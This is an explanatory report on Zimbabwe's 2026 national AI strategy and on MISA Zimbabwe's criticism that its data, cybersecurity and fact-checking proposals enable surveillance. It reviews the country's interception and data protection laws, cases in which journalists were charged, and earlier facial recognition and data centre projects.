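# Zimbabwe's national AI strategy and the criticism of its surveillance provisions

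## The June 2026 criticism and the background it needs

Zimbabwe's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030 is the government's five-year plan to build up AI skills, computing power and data systems, and to bring AI into farming, mining, health care, finance and public administration. Cabinet approved the strategy in October 2025, and the government launched it on 13 March 2026. On 23 June 2026 the press-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe, the Zimbabwean chapter of the Media Institute of Southern Africa, published its objections in a paper by Helen Sithole, *Implications of Zimbabwe’s National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression*. The paper singles out three proposals: a central platform for government data, a cybersecurity centre that would use AI to detect threats in real time, and an AI system for checking the truth of media and government communications.

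In the June analysis, Sithole argues that the state would gain new means of watching people and steering what they read before Zimbabwe had the laws and independent bodies to restrain it. Sithole does not accuse the strategy of explicitly mandating censorship, but says it creates "an enabling environment" in which software could sort and suppress speech, and officials could justify doing so, with no clear legal limit on them. allAfrica (2026), an online distributor of African news, carried the piece the next day as a press release, and The Standard reprinted it on Sunday 5 July under the title *Implications of Zim’s National AI Strategy on freedom of expression*.

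The article analyses a policy document. Sithole reports no interviews, leaked plans or contracts, and the three systems were still proposals, so there was no record of their use to examine. Sithole argues that AI lets a government process far more messages and records than officials could read, and that the strategy does not specify who would supervise the new systems, what limits would apply to the data or how anyone could contest a result. Sithole adds that the Zimbabwean state has a history of surveillance, and of citing something like the national interest when it restricts speech, and concludes that together these create the conditions for misuse. Someone who trusts the government to write the missing rules later can accept each of the factual claims and still reject the conclusion, so the argument depends heavily on the state's record and on how far existing law already supplies the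 limits that the strategy omits.

In the June analysis, Sithole criticises the strategy for centralisation without safeguards and for open-ended mandates. Sithole also faults it for assuming a digitally integrated country, when connectivity is patchy, skills are thin and institutions are weak. This last criticism is in tension with the others, because a state that cannot run these systems well would presumably struggle to use them for mass surveillance. The criticisms are compatible only if collecting data takes less competence than protecting it, an assumption Sithole does not state.

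### MISA Zimbabwe and the series

The regional body grew out of a meeting in Botswana in December 1989, where media workers discussed how governments in southern Africa were harassing journalists. MISA's *Who we are* dates its formal creation to September 1992, a year after the Windhoek Declaration, a statement of principles that called an independent and pluralistic press essential to democracy and economic development. According to MISA Zimbabwe's *Who we are*, the Zimbabwean chapter registered as a trust on 27 August 1995 and opened a full secretariat two years later. Its members, who number about 200 and include journalists, media houses, bloggers and media students, elect a five-member governing council every three years.

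The chapter has more weight in the region than one would expect from those numbers. The Sigrid Rausing Trust, a funder, says in its *Grantee profile* that the chapter has served as secretariat for the MISA network since June 2021. MISA's own account, written for CIMA, a media-assistance centre in Washington, says the chapter leads on digital rights.

It is also a campaigning organisation whose stated mission is to "lobby and advocate" for free expression, access to information and private communication. The June analysis accordingly focuses on dangers to those three rights and gives little space to how joined-up records might help a hospital or a pension office. Many of the group's members could be imprisoned under speech laws, so it knows closely how those laws work and has an obvious stake in the outcome.

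The group also sees merit in the strategy. Sithole calls it conceptually coherent and a genuine effort to place AI within national development. Three months later, MISA Zimbabwe's *Access to information and information integrity inseparable in the digital age* (2026) described the strategy as an opportunity for Zimbabwe to do more than consume foreign technology.

The June analysis belongs to a series on the strategy and digital rights that Sithole curates, and MISA Zimbabwe published companion pieces over the following weeks. *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe’s Digital Sector* (2026), dated 1 July, covers the bodies that would govern AI. MISA Zimbabwe accepts that AI cuts across ministries and that a central structure can help coordination, but objects that the proposed one places policy, regulation and execution in a single hierarchy headed by the President. MISA Zimbabwe's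 *Digital Inclusion and Gender Equity in Zimbabwe* (2026), from 9 July, argues that the flagship projects favour towns, established institutions and people who are already online. The Standard ran a MISA Zimbabwe article on inequality ten days later. The privacy and speech argument is therefore part of a wider complaint about how the strategy distributes power and advantage.

### A strategy and an Act of Parliament

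An Act starts as a bill, which both houses of Parliament pass, the President signs and the government publishes in the official Gazette. It is then binding law that can create offences and give officials powers and duties, and a court can enforce it or strike it down if it conflicts with the Constitution. A national strategy needs only Cabinet approval, and ministries are then supposed to organise their work and spending around it. Its authority, in the words of the June analysis, is "political and administrative, not binding". Ignoring a strategy is not an offence, and a citizen cannot ordinarily sue because a promised oversight body was never set up.

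Friendlier commentators also say the strategy needs enforceable rules. Magaya, in *Strategy without statute*, concludes that Zimbabwe's 73-page document completed "the easier half of AI governance", with legislation and enforcement still to come. Sagomba, in *From national AI strategy to national policy*, a column in the state-controlled Herald, praises the strategy as a national compass and asks the ministry to follow it with enforceable standards and budget lines.

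Because the strategy has no legal force, citizens cannot go to court to enforce its commitments to human dignity, privacy, transparency and accountability, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists in its database of national AI policies. The strategy also cannot by itself authorise an official to open anyone's messages. The state needs a new or existing statute for that, though Sithole expects ministers to cite the strategy when they draft new laws.

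### The three rights in the Constitution

Zimbabwe's 2013 Constitution contains a Declaration of Rights that binds every government agency at every level. Section 57 gives every person a right to privacy, which includes freedom from five things: entry into one's home without permission, searches, seizure of possessions, infringement of the privacy of one's communications, and disclosure of one's health condition. The fourth covers interception of calls and messages. The section does not name personal data in government databases, but the word "includes" leaves the list open, and the fifth covers health records.

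Section 61 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and communicate information, and freedom of the media, including the confidentiality of journalists' sources. Surveillance that reveals who spoke to a reporter can therefore affect section 61 rights even if nothing is censored. The section does not protect incitement to violence, hate speech, malicious injury to a person's reputation or dignity, or malicious or unwarranted breach of privacy. Falsehood alone is not excluded, so a government that wants to penalise a statement merely for being untrue must justify the penalty as a limitation of the right.

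Section 62 covers access to information separately, on narrower terms. Citizens and permanent residents, including the Zimbabwean media, may obtain information held by the state where public accountability requires it. Any person may obtain information from anyone, public or private, where they need it to exercise or protect a right. The section also lets people demand that the state correct or delete false or misleading information it holds about them, which would matter a great deal if ministries began to pool their records.

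Under section 85, a person, or an association acting for its members, may go to court where a right "has been, is being or is likely to be infringed". In principle, MISA Zimbabwe could therefore challenge one of the proposed systems before it was switched on. But it would need more specific evidence than a paragraph in a strategy, because a judge cannot easily find an infringement likely without knowing who will collect what data, and under which powers.

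### Legality, necessity and proportionality

None of the three rights is absolute. The Constitution bars any limitation of a few rights, such as freedom from torture and the right to a fair trial, and allows the state to limit the rest under section 86. A limitation must rest on "a law of general application" and be "fair, reasonable, necessary and justifiable in a democratic society". This is "a fairly high standard", according to a legal paper in MISA's archive. Section 86 also lists matters for courts to weigh, including the nature of the right, the purpose and extent of the limitation, and whether a less restrictive way of achieving the purpose exists. Human-rights lawyers commonly summarise such conditions as a three-part test. Zimbabwean courts have reason to consider this test because section 46 requires them to take international law into account when they interpret the Declaration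 of Rights.

Legality means that the power to intrude comes from a published law, clear enough for people to know roughly when the state may use it. An internal instruction, however sensible, does not meet this test, and neither does a strategy. Necessity means that the measure serves a legitimate purpose that no less intrusive measure would achieve. Proportionality weighs the measure's benefits against its harm to the people it affects, including those not suspected of anything. A measure has to pass all three tests, so even one based on a clear statute can fail if the statute authorises too much.

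Section 86 of the Constitution accepts defence, public safety, public order, public morality, public health, town planning and "the general public interest" as purposes, so purpose alone rules out very little. The June analysis complains that the strategy invokes the national interest without defining it, but this complaint is somewhat weakened because "the general public interest" is nearly as loose. Sithole's better point is that the Constitution surrounds its phrase with further conditions, while the strategy does not tie its language to any such conditions.

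Suppose detectives investigating a kidnapping show a judge that ordinary inquiries have failed and ask, under a published interception law, to listen to one suspect's phone for fourteen days. The order names the number, and the law requires them to destroy anything irrelevant to the case. The measure very likely passes because it is authorised by statute, serves a serious purpose, comes after less intrusive methods have failed, and affects mainly one person for two weeks.

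MISA Zimbabwe's example of a measure that fails is section 93L of the Postal and Telecommunications Amendment Bill of 2025. It says the clause would let private companies and their employees detain communications on mere suspicion, with the Prosecutor-General giving authorisation only afterwards and no judge having to approve anything beforehand. If enacted, the clause would give the power a statutory basis, so the main difficulty is whether the power is necessary and proportionate. A narrower rule could, for instance, allow a short hold and require a judge's decision within a day or two. That would cover the emergencies a defender of the clause might cite, in which waiting for a judge would let a dangerous message or parcel through, and section 86 tells courts to look for a workable narrower rule of this kind. This is an advocacy group's reading of a bill, and a court might interpret the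 clause more favourably.

MISA Zimbabwe adds independent oversight to the test, on the grounds that regional and international standards require it. Section 86 does not mention oversight, but it can still be relevant, because a power that a judge checks is usually a less restrictive means than one that officials check themselves.

These standards are harder to apply to the strategy than to a bill. To judge proportionality, a court must know what kinds of data would be collected, how many people would be affected and how long the data would be stored, so it cannot assess a proposal that omits these facts. The omission is a reason to demand answers before the government builds the systems, but it does not by itself show that they would be unlawful.

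### The political setting

The Zimbabwe African National Union–Patriotic Front (ZANU-PF) has governed since independence in 1980. Emmerson Mnangagwa became president in 2017, after the military intervened to remove Robert Mugabe, and has largely kept the security apparatus of the Mugabe years. The state's Monitoring Centre, which handles cybersecurity and the interception of communications, is under the Office of the President. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. Its *Zimbabwe* (2026) gives the country 25 out of 100, one point lower than the year before, and classes it as "Not Free". It gives 1 out of 4 for whether people can voice political views without fear of surveillance or retribution.

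Zimbabwe's internet is somewhat freer than the country as a whole. Freedom House scored it 50 out of 100, "Partly Free", in 2025. That is still the latest score because the organisation cut 34 countries, including Zimbabwe, from its next survey (Vesteinsson, 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). Zimbabwe got full marks for not blocking websites but 2 out of 6 on state surveillance, and the authorities arrested journalists and ordinary users for what they posted online. Tools that identify people arguably matter more than tools that filter content when the state leaves posts up and arrests the people who wrote them.

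Sithole wants Parliament to legislate the missing safeguards. The day after the June analysis appeared, the Senate voted by 75 to 4 to lengthen presidential terms from five years to seven. ZANU-PF alone lacked a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and The Zimbabwean's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa’s term* (2026) reports that traditional leaders and a bloc of opposition senators supplied the remaining votes. Mnangagwa signed the amendment on 7 July. It keeps him in office until 2030. Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026) notes that it also transfers the choice of president from voters to Parliament.

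Groups that might press for safeguards are less free to do so than they were. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Zimbabwe* (2026) reports that an April 2025 law allows the authorities to deregister certain nongovernmental groups and seize their assets.

Any challenge to an AI system under sections 57, 61 or 62 could end up in the Constitutional Court, and the amendment also affects the courts. *Man launches fresh Constitutional Court bid to nullify Mnangagwa term extension* (The Zimbabwean, 2026) reports one applicant's complaint that Parliament altered the sections on the composition of the judiciary and the Constitutional Court without first publishing those changes in the bill. *An early window into today’s Con Court* (Zamchiya, 2026) reports that the Court heard that case and another on 18 November and reserved judgment in both, and that two more challenges were listed for the following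 week.

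## Surveillance and online speech law, 2007 to 2025

How much the strategy's missing safeguards matter depends mainly on two existing statutes. The Interception of Communications Act of 2007 governs the interception of calls, messages and letters. The Cyber and Data Protection Act, in force since 11 March 2022, governs personal data. It also amended parts of the 2007 Act and added a group of online offences to the criminal code.

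### Warrants from a minister

Zimbabwe's *Interception of Communications Act* (2007) makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to intentionally intercept a communication without a warrant or the consent of one party. Four officials or their nominees may apply for a warrant: the chief of defence intelligence, the head of the President's national security department (the Central Intelligence Organisation, or CIO), the police commissioner and the head of the revenue authority.

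They apply for warrants to a minister rather than a judge. The Act gives the power to issue warrants to the Minister of Transport and Communications but lets the President assign it to any other minister. The choice of minister became politically contested in 2009, when ZANU-PF shared power with the opposition. The Standard's *Mugabe Loyalists Fight to spy on Citizens* (2009) identified Nelson Chamisa, an opposition politician, as the minister who could then issue warrants.

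An application must set out the facts, the period requested and the reasons for expecting useful evidence. It must also state whether ordinary investigation has failed or explain why it probably would. This last requirement resembles the necessity test in section 86 of the Constitution, but the Act waives the requirement for any "serious offence", meaning one with a maximum sentence of four years or more.

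The minister must then have reasonable grounds to believe either that the case involves a serious offence by an organised criminal group or an offence on certain statutory lists, or that the agency needs information about a threat. This can be an actual threat to national security or to a compelling national economic interest, or a "potential threat" to public safety or national security. The last ground is the loosest because it does not require anyone to have committed or planned a crime.

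A warrant must give the name and address of the person whose communications the agency will intercept. On that wording, a warrant cannot cover everyone on a network, which would be an obstacle to any AI system that scanned the content of private messages in bulk. But the application has to identify the target only "if known", so the drafting is not quite consistent.

Each warrant and each renewal lasts up to three months. In security and organised-crime cases, the minister can grant the first renewal alone and the second after consulting the Prosecutor-General. The Administrative Court decides only from the third renewal onwards, so a warrant issued against an activist on 1 January, on the "potential threat" ground, could run until the end of September before a judge saw it. For the listed offences, the court decides renewals after six months. In both kinds of case, the court hears only the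 agency's side.

Telephone and internet companies must build interception access into their networks in advance and pay for the equipment. The networks must allow real-time, full-time monitoring by several agencies at once, without the target noticing, and send intercepted material to the Monitoring Centre. Companies must also register customers' names, addresses and identity numbers, and store records of who contacted whom, when and, where applicable, from where. A company that fails to assist risks a fine, or up to three years in prison for those responsible. The officials who may apply for warrants can also demand an encryption key by written notice, without a minister's signature, if they reasonably believe the demand is necessary and proportionate. Refusal carries up to five years in prison.

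The interception equipment is permanent, but permission to use it is supposed to be individual and temporary. The warrant procedure provides most of the protection, so it matters who oversees the minister.

### The Monitoring Centre and its judges

The 2021 reform gave the Monitoring Centre its present form, as a unit in the Office of the President. Agencies may carry out authorised interceptions only through the Centre. It also advises on cybercrime policy and implements it, coordinates cybersecurity across the public and private sectors, and provides a 24-hour national contact point. The Centre also oversees whether officials enforce the Act reasonably and with regard to human rights, so it partly supervises itself.

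The reform added a Cybersecurity Committee of eleven members, all appointed by the minister. Ten come from state bodies, including the police and the CIO, which also apply for warrants. The eleventh seat is open to anyone whose presence a particular warrant may require. No seat is reserved for a judge. The committee advises the minister on whether the grounds for a warrant exist, but the minister can issue a provisional warrant before hearing from it. If the minister later withdraws that warrant on the committee's advice, anything the agency did before the withdrawal remains valid.

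The Centre is subject to some judicial oversight, so the statement in the June analysis that it has "no judicial oversight" is wrong if taken literally. The Administrative Court decides the later renewals of warrants, as stated in a legal summary on MISA's own data portal, and anyone aggrieved by a warrant may ask the same court to set it aside. Evidence from an unlawful interception is also inadmissible in a criminal trial unless the court allows it.

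But Sithole is right about the stage that matters most, because no judge approves the first warrant. The right of appeal is also close to useless for most targets. They have a month to appeal after learning of the warrant, but the Act does not require anyone to tell them, and officials who disclose an interception without authority can go to prison. A fairer claim would be that the Centre works without prior judicial approval and with little effective judicial review.

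As another check, the minister must send the Prosecutor-General a summary of each year's warrants, excluding any that were renewed, within three months of the end of the year. The Prosecutor-General can ask for details and make recommendations, which the minister must follow. However, this review happens only after the warrants have been issued, and the Act does not require the minister to publish any figures or report to Parliament.

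The same 2021 reform relies on magistrates to approve other police requests. According to a guide to Zimbabwean law hosted by Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and rights groups, police must apply to a magistrate for subscriber information, such as who owns a number, in a criminal investigation. They need a similar order to collect traffic data, the record of a message's origin, destination and timing. To listen to calls, however, the police commissioner applies to a minister. It is hard to see why the greater intrusion should have the less independent check, or why courts that can handle requests for subscriber information could not handle requests to intercept calls.

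### Personal data and its exemptions

Zimbabwe's *Cyber and Data Protection Act, 2021* limits databases more strictly than the June analysis might suggest. It gives people the right to know how an organisation will use their information, to see it, to object to its processing, and to have false or misleading data corrected or deleted. Organisations must collect data for explicit purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes, a practice known as function creep. These rules apply to public bodies as well as companies.

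Under the Act, whoever controls the data must notify the data protection authority before an automated operation begins. The notice must state the purpose, the kinds of data and people involved, planned links with other systems, and how long the data will be kept. The authority must also keep a register of automated processing that the public can inspect. These rules would apparently require a national data platform to disclose much of what Sithole finds missing from the strategy. However, the authority can exempt some categories of processing from notification, and the Act does not make clear whether appointing a data protection officer is enough to qualify for an exemption.

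Consent gives less protection against the state. A ministry can process ordinary personal information without consent to perform a public-interest task or exercise its official authority. Processing sensitive data, which the Act defines to include political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership and financial history, normally requires written consent, as does processing biometric data such as a fingerprint or facial template. In both cases the requirement does not apply where processing is "necessary to comply with national security laws", or where a law authorises it for reasons of substantial public interest. Biometric data can also be processed without consent to prevent imminent danger or deal with a specific offence.

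These exemptions remove the need for consent, but as drafted they do not release an agency from its duties to process data fairly, keep it accurate and limit it to what is necessary. Section 11 is more open-ended. It allows the minister responsible for the Monitoring Centre to give directions on sensitive information affecting national security or "the interests of the State", a phrase the Act does not define. The minister in charge of surveillance can therefore influence how the privacy rules apply to it.

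Section 25 lets people object to being bound by a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if it would change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. They lose this right if they consented or if the decision rests on "a provision established by law", and section 25 does not guarantee them an explanation or a human review in those cases. The word "solely" narrows the right further. If a program flags an account as a threat and an official approves the flag after a glance, the government could argue that a human made the decision.

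The Act has no express exemption for journalism either. In NewsDay's *Turning journalism into a legal hazard*, the journalist and lawyer Zororai Nkomo asks how a reporter is supposed to get a corrupt politician's written consent to examine the politician's finances. The public-interest exceptions may help, but Nkomo points out that reporters cannot know how the authority and the courts will interpret them.

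### POTRAZ as regulator and watchdog

The Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of Zimbabwe (POTRAZ) is the data protection authority. It investigates complaints, inspects security measures and can challenge unlawful administrative acts in court. Under the Act, POTRAZ is not subject to anyone's direction or control when lawfully carrying out these functions. People can appeal its decisions to the Administrative Court.

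POTRAZ also has duties that conflict with its role as a privacy watchdog. Under the 2007 Act, it issues the directive that specifies what interception equipment operators must buy and how that equipment connects to the Monitoring Centre, and it nominates a member of the committee that advises on warrants. It must act in consultation with the information minister when it goes to court over a privacy violation. MISA Zimbabwe reports that under the strategy POTRAZ would also house the steering committee for the AI programme, so it would be judging the privacy of projects it was helping to run. None of this proves that POTRAZ has failed to protect anyone, but a watchdog with fewer ties to the state's surveillance system would be more credible.

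According to allAfrica, the government issued Statutory Instrument 155 on 13 September 2024, with regulations on licensing data controllers and appointing data protection officers. These officers are supposed to monitor compliance within an organisation and handle requests from the public. Licensing gives POTRAZ a list of who holds personal data and some leverage over them, but it does not change the national security exemptions.

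### Section 164C and the offences around it

The June analysis attributes section 164C to the Cyber and Data Protection Act, which has only 37 sections. Section 35 of that Act inserted the offence into the criminal code, the Criminal Law (Codification and Reform) Act, where it remains. Journalists and campaigners often use the same shorthand as Sithole. The mistake is minor, but it matters for reform because a better data protection law would not remove the offence, and Parliament would probably have to amend the code.

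To convict someone under section 164C, prosecutors must prove that the accused used a computer to distribute data about an identified or identifiable person, knew the data was false, and intended to cause psychological or economic harm. The maximum sentence is five years. Sithole describes the section as criminalising "false data messages", which leaves out most of these elements. The section does not cover honest mistakes or false claims that identify nobody, such as a false claim about the maize harvest.

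Nkomo fears that an official's denial could be enough to start a case and leave the reporter having to prove the story. This goes too far as a reading of the section, because the wording keeps the burden of proof on the prosecution. It is more plausible as a prediction about practice, since police can arrest a reporter and take a phone long before prosecutors have to prove knowledge or intent.

Several neighbouring offences are easy to confuse with this one:

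- Section 164 covers messages intended to incite violence or damage to property, and carries up to five years.
- Section 164B covers messages intended to harass, humiliate or demean, among other things. Truth is no obstacle to a charge, and the maximum is ten years.
- Section 31, an older false-news offence, carries up to twenty years, according to the guide hosted by Global Network Initiative.
- Section 33 punishes undermining the authority of the President or insulting the President.

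### The journalists charged

Police first used section 164C against journalists in August 2022. They charged Wisdom Mdzungairi, editor-in-chief of the newspaper group Alpha Media Holdings, and the reporter Desmond Chingarande over a story about a legal dispute involving a Harare cemetery. MISA Zimbabwe's *AMH journalists charged with publishing false data messages* (2022) cites the section and, unlike the June analysis, places it in the criminal code.

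In September 2022 detectives arrested Hope Chizuzu, a freelance sports reporter, on a complaint from two board members of Dynamos Football Club. They charged Chizuzu under section 164C and kept a phone and an iPad for "further investigations", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Zimbabwean authorities charge journalist Hope Chizuzu under cybercrime law* (2022). Chizuzu said even the complainants' statement did not identify the supposed falsehoods. In February 2026 Pellagia Mupurwa of Zimbo Live faced a charge of the same name, according to a report carried by allAfrica.

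None of these accounts reports a verdict. They support Sithole's statement that the authorities have used the section against journalists, four of them in these accounts. Sithole's further claim that the journalists were exercising constitutionally protected speech is harder to establish. Section 61 of the Constitution does not protect malicious injury to reputation, so whether the speech was protected would depend on each story's content and what its author knew.

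The best-known prosecution is for incitement. MISA Zimbabwe's *Journalist Mhlanga charged with transmitting data messages inciting violence* (2025) reports that police charged Blessed Mhlanga of the online channel HStv on 24 February 2025 with two counts under section 164. The charges followed interviews with Blessed Geza, a war veteran in the ruling party who had called on Mnangagwa to resign. The news site ZimLive quoted Mhlanga's lawyers as citing section 136, but the offence they described matches section 164.

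Mhlanga spent more than ten weeks in custody before getting bail on 7 May. CPJ's *Blessed Mhlanga* records that he and a co-accused manager at Alpha Media Holdings pleaded not guilty when their trial began in mid-July. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate issued an arrest warrant when Mhlanga missed a hearing. The defence produced a medical report saying he was in South Africa for treatment, and the prosecutor questioned its authenticity, according to MISA Zimbabwe's *Warrant of arrest issued for journalist Mhlanga* (2026). By June Mhlanga was in exile.

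Faith Zaba, editor of the Zimbabwe Independent, was charged under section 33 after the paper ran a satirical column headed "When You Become a Mafia State" in July 2025. Prosecutors alleged that the column was materially false, but they did not charge Zaba under section 164C. A magistrate refused to quash the charge in December, but the High Court quashed it in June 2026. Zaba was held in a maximum-security prison for part of that time. ZLHR, the lawyers' group that represented Zaba, called the ruling an absolute victory for free expression.

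People use the phrase "false information" loosely. In another example, CPJ reports that police charged Garikai Mafirakureva of the Masvingo Mirror with publishing false information after a story that mentioned the police. The offence carried a maximum sentence of two years, which does not match section 164C.

### The government's reasons

The government denies using criminal law to silence dissent, according to The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwean court acquits journalist of hostility towards president* (2026). The stated purpose of the Cyber and Data Protection Act is to increase cybersecurity and build trust in digital technology. The plan for such a law predates Mnangagwa's presidency. The Council of Europe's *Politiques / stratégies en matière de cybercriminalité* traces it to a 2016 technology policy that called for cyber laws, and finds that the Act covers some provisions of the Budapest Convention,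 the main international treaty on cybercrime.

State media have defended the law to the public. After Mhlanga's arrest, *Understanding the Cyber and Data Protection Act*, by the Herald's fact-check editor, Sifelani Tsiko, described data protection as a way to safeguard the fundamental right to privacy. The Herald's *Zimbabwe’s Cyber and Data Protection Act in perspective* stresses that the rules also bind government agencies.

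Much of this argument is persuasive. The reform outlawed the sharing of intimate images without consent and strengthened the law on hacking and child abuse material, and few critics would want those provisions gone. The 2007 Act makes private wiretapping a crime and gives state interception a published legal basis, so it meets at least part of the legality test. The argument is weaker for the provisions that critics attack. Catching hackers does not require a minister to sign warrants, and the Budapest Convention does not ask for an offence like section 164C. Civil defamation suits can address malicious lies online without sending reporters to jail, though they are slow, and a defender could say that such lies can ruin a private person within hours.

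### Mudau on surveillance and elections

The fullest recent legal critique is *The ramifications of communication surveillance laws on human rights pertinent to elections* (2025) by Paul Mudau, a constitutional lawyer at the University of South Africa. Mudau compares Zimbabwe's statutes with its Constitution and international standards, and uses published research to describe how surveillance works in practice. Mudau concludes that the 2007 Act violates the right to privacy and makes elections less fair, mainly because ministers authorise surveillance without a judge's approval and because the Act does not protect journalists' sources or lawyers' conversations with clients.

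Mudau's strongest argument is the comparison of the 2007 Act with a 2019 declaration by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The declaration asks states to require prior approval from an independent judge, tell targets within a reasonable time after surveillance ends, and submit the system to regular independent review. The Act does not meet the first two conditions and meets the third only weakly, through a yearly summary for the Prosecutor-General. Mudau recommends judicial warrants, notification, published statistics, an independent oversight board and a ban on targeting people for their political affiliation.

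The article is less reliable on the effects of surveillance. Mudau conducted no interviews and analysed no voting data, so the claims that surveillance causes self-censorship and discourages turnout rely on other research, some of which used interviews. Some of the legal analysis is also imprecise. Mudau treats the Data Protection Act and the Cyber and Data Protection Act as separate laws, though they are the same one, and suggests that classing political opinions as "sensitive data" could help the state flag hostile content. The Act gives sensitive data stricter protection, and the danger comes from the security exemption.

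Mudau also calls the judiciary "highly politicised and partisan", yet urges citizens to challenge surveillance laws in court. If the courts are that partisan, having judges instead of a minister issue warrants would achieve less than reformers hope. The High Court's decision for Zaba suggests that judges sometimes rule against the state in politically sensitive cases. However, Zaba had a published column and a charge sheet to contest, which the target of a secret warrant would not have.

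## Facial recognition, smart cities and state databases before the strategy

By the end of 2025 Zimbabwe had a central government data centre, a biometric voters' roll, automated passport gates at Harare's main airport, and police traffic cameras in its two largest cities. The government had also announced a national facial recognition system, but there is no good public evidence that it was working. Press and advocacy reports often confuse announced systems with working ones, describing an agreement signed in 2018 some years later as a camera network already in use. The government has contributed to the confusion by disclosing little about its contracts or what became of each project after the launch.

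### The CloudWalk agreement

In March 2018 CloudWalk Technology, a facial recognition company from Guangzhou, China, signed a framework agreement with Zimbabwe. Marbridge Daily's *CloudWalk to Provide AI Tech and Equipment for Zimbabwe's Finance, Security Industries* (2018), which summarises the company's own announcement, says CloudWalk would supply technology for finance, public security and airports. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* adds railway and bus stations, and a national database of faces. Neither gives a price. A framework agreement usually records the parties' intentions and leaves quantities and payment to later contracts, so it is weak evidence that CloudWalk delivered anything. MISA Zimbabwe's *Digest* (2018), written that May, called the details of Zimbabwe's new agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on a Chinese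 newspaper, the Global Times, for its information about CloudWalk.

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train it on a large set of photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not. A passport gate compares the traveller's face only with the passport photograph. To identify a stranger in a crowd, the software must compare the face with every template in a stored collection, called a gallery, and report any whose similarity exceeds a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want but also produces more false matches.

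One false match in every 100,000 comparisons would hardly matter at a passport gate, but at that rate a search through five million faces would return about 50 wrong candidates for each face searched. If the error rate for one group were ten times higher, the same search would return about 500.

Such differences arise partly because software trained on few dark-skinned faces is worse at telling them apart, and poor lighting can add to the problem. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, published by the American privacy group EPIC, cites the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who demonstrated racial and gender bias in facial analysis software. Their best-known test examined programs that guess a person's sex, which is a different task from matching identities. The gap has also probably narrowed since around 2018. CloudWalk and Hikvision, the other Chinese supplier,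 do not appear to have published error rates for Zimbabwean faces.

CloudWalk therefore had a commercial reason to want Zimbabwean data. The government was to hand over biometric data to train the company's software, according to *Surveillance to consolidate political power*, the Zimbabwe Independent's extract from a report for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The extract adds that the deal reportedly stalled when the government learned that the facial data would go to China and asked for a discount.

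Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* gives a conflicting account, in which CloudWalk was already collecting the data of millions of registered voters. The article argues against the government and presents no contract or leaked file. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* repeats much of the claim but relies on Global Voices, so it adds little independent support. The data transfer may have happened, but it remains unproven.

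### Hikvision, Huawei and street cameras

The security camera maker Hikvision signed a memorandum of understanding with a presidential adviser in 2018. According to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control*, the company donated facial recognition technology for border posts, airports and other points of entry. The official statement reproduced in Techzim's *Government Acknowledges Facial Recognition System In The Works* went further, describing a nationwide surveillance system with local developers building the hardware. Global Voices says airports and border posts were already using Hikvision's software, but does not name them.

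Privacy International, a campaign group in London, cites reports from March 2020 that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had "allegedly" received US$20 million to begin installing a grid of public cameras, with Hikvision supplying the facial recognition software. The payment was supposedly part of a five-year, US$100 million smart city project. Global Voices later stated the payment as fact.

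Context's *Zimbabwe's cyber city*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report from 2023, says police had installed traffic cameras in Harare and Bulawayo with Huawei's help. CITE's *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns*, an undated article from a Bulawayo news organisation, describes cameras capable of facial recognition in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls. Such cameras can identify people only when connected to matching software and a database of known faces, and CITE does not report that anyone had connected them. Courteney Mukoyi, who runs a legal foundation, told CITE that cameras for catching speeding drivers might be proportionate, while tracking people's movements nationwide by their faces might not be.

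### Voters' photographs and identity records

The voters' roll would be an obvious source of photographs for facial recognition. Before the 2018 election, citizens had to submit their photographs, fingerprints, identity numbers and home addresses to one digital system. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) reports that both the ruling party and the opposition promoted the system as a guard against "ghost" voters. During the campaign, thousands of people received text messages urging them to vote for ZANU-PF, and many suspected that the electoral commission's data had leaked, which the commission denied. The messages show that the sender had people's phone numbers, but these could have come from elsewhere, and they don't show what happened to the photographs.

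The best general survey of the state's use of AI in this period is *Navigating the Implications of AI on Digital Democracy in Zimbabwe* (Msonza, 2025), a country study for CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda. Msonza found no public evidence that the voter or identity systems used facial recognition or predictive profiling. Zimbabwe did not have a full digital identity system in mid-2023, and in July 2025 the government was still announcing digital cards for Harare and Bulawayo.

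Msonza's study also describes the state putting personal records to a new use during the pandemic. Officials said a "sophisticated algorithm" was using bank and mobile-money data to choose who received relief payments. One of Msonza's interviewees complained that the criteria and the datasets were unclear. A family refused help would have struggled to contest the decision without this information.

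### The National Data Centre

President Mnangagwa opened the National Data Centre in Harare on 24 February 2021. The government had signed the contract in 2014, but a lack of money delayed the project until 2018. China supported the work, and the technology company Inspur was one of the partners. At the launch, Vice President Constantino Chiwenga said all government data would go into "a single repository" (Murwira, *New dawn for Zim . . . as President launches Data Centre*). Mnangagwa was already using a dashboard linked to the centre to check what ministers told him.

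Charles Wekwete, a retired brigadier general who headed the e-government unit, explained how officials would use the data centre. A police officer on patrol could enter a number plate to learn whether the car was stolen or uninsured, then check the driver's licence number to see whether the licence was fake. Tollgates could run the same checks automatically. Someone applying for a passport might need to give only an identity number, and the other details would appear. According to Murwira, in *Data centre game changer for digital economy*, Wekwete acknowledged that some of this might require changes to rules and laws.

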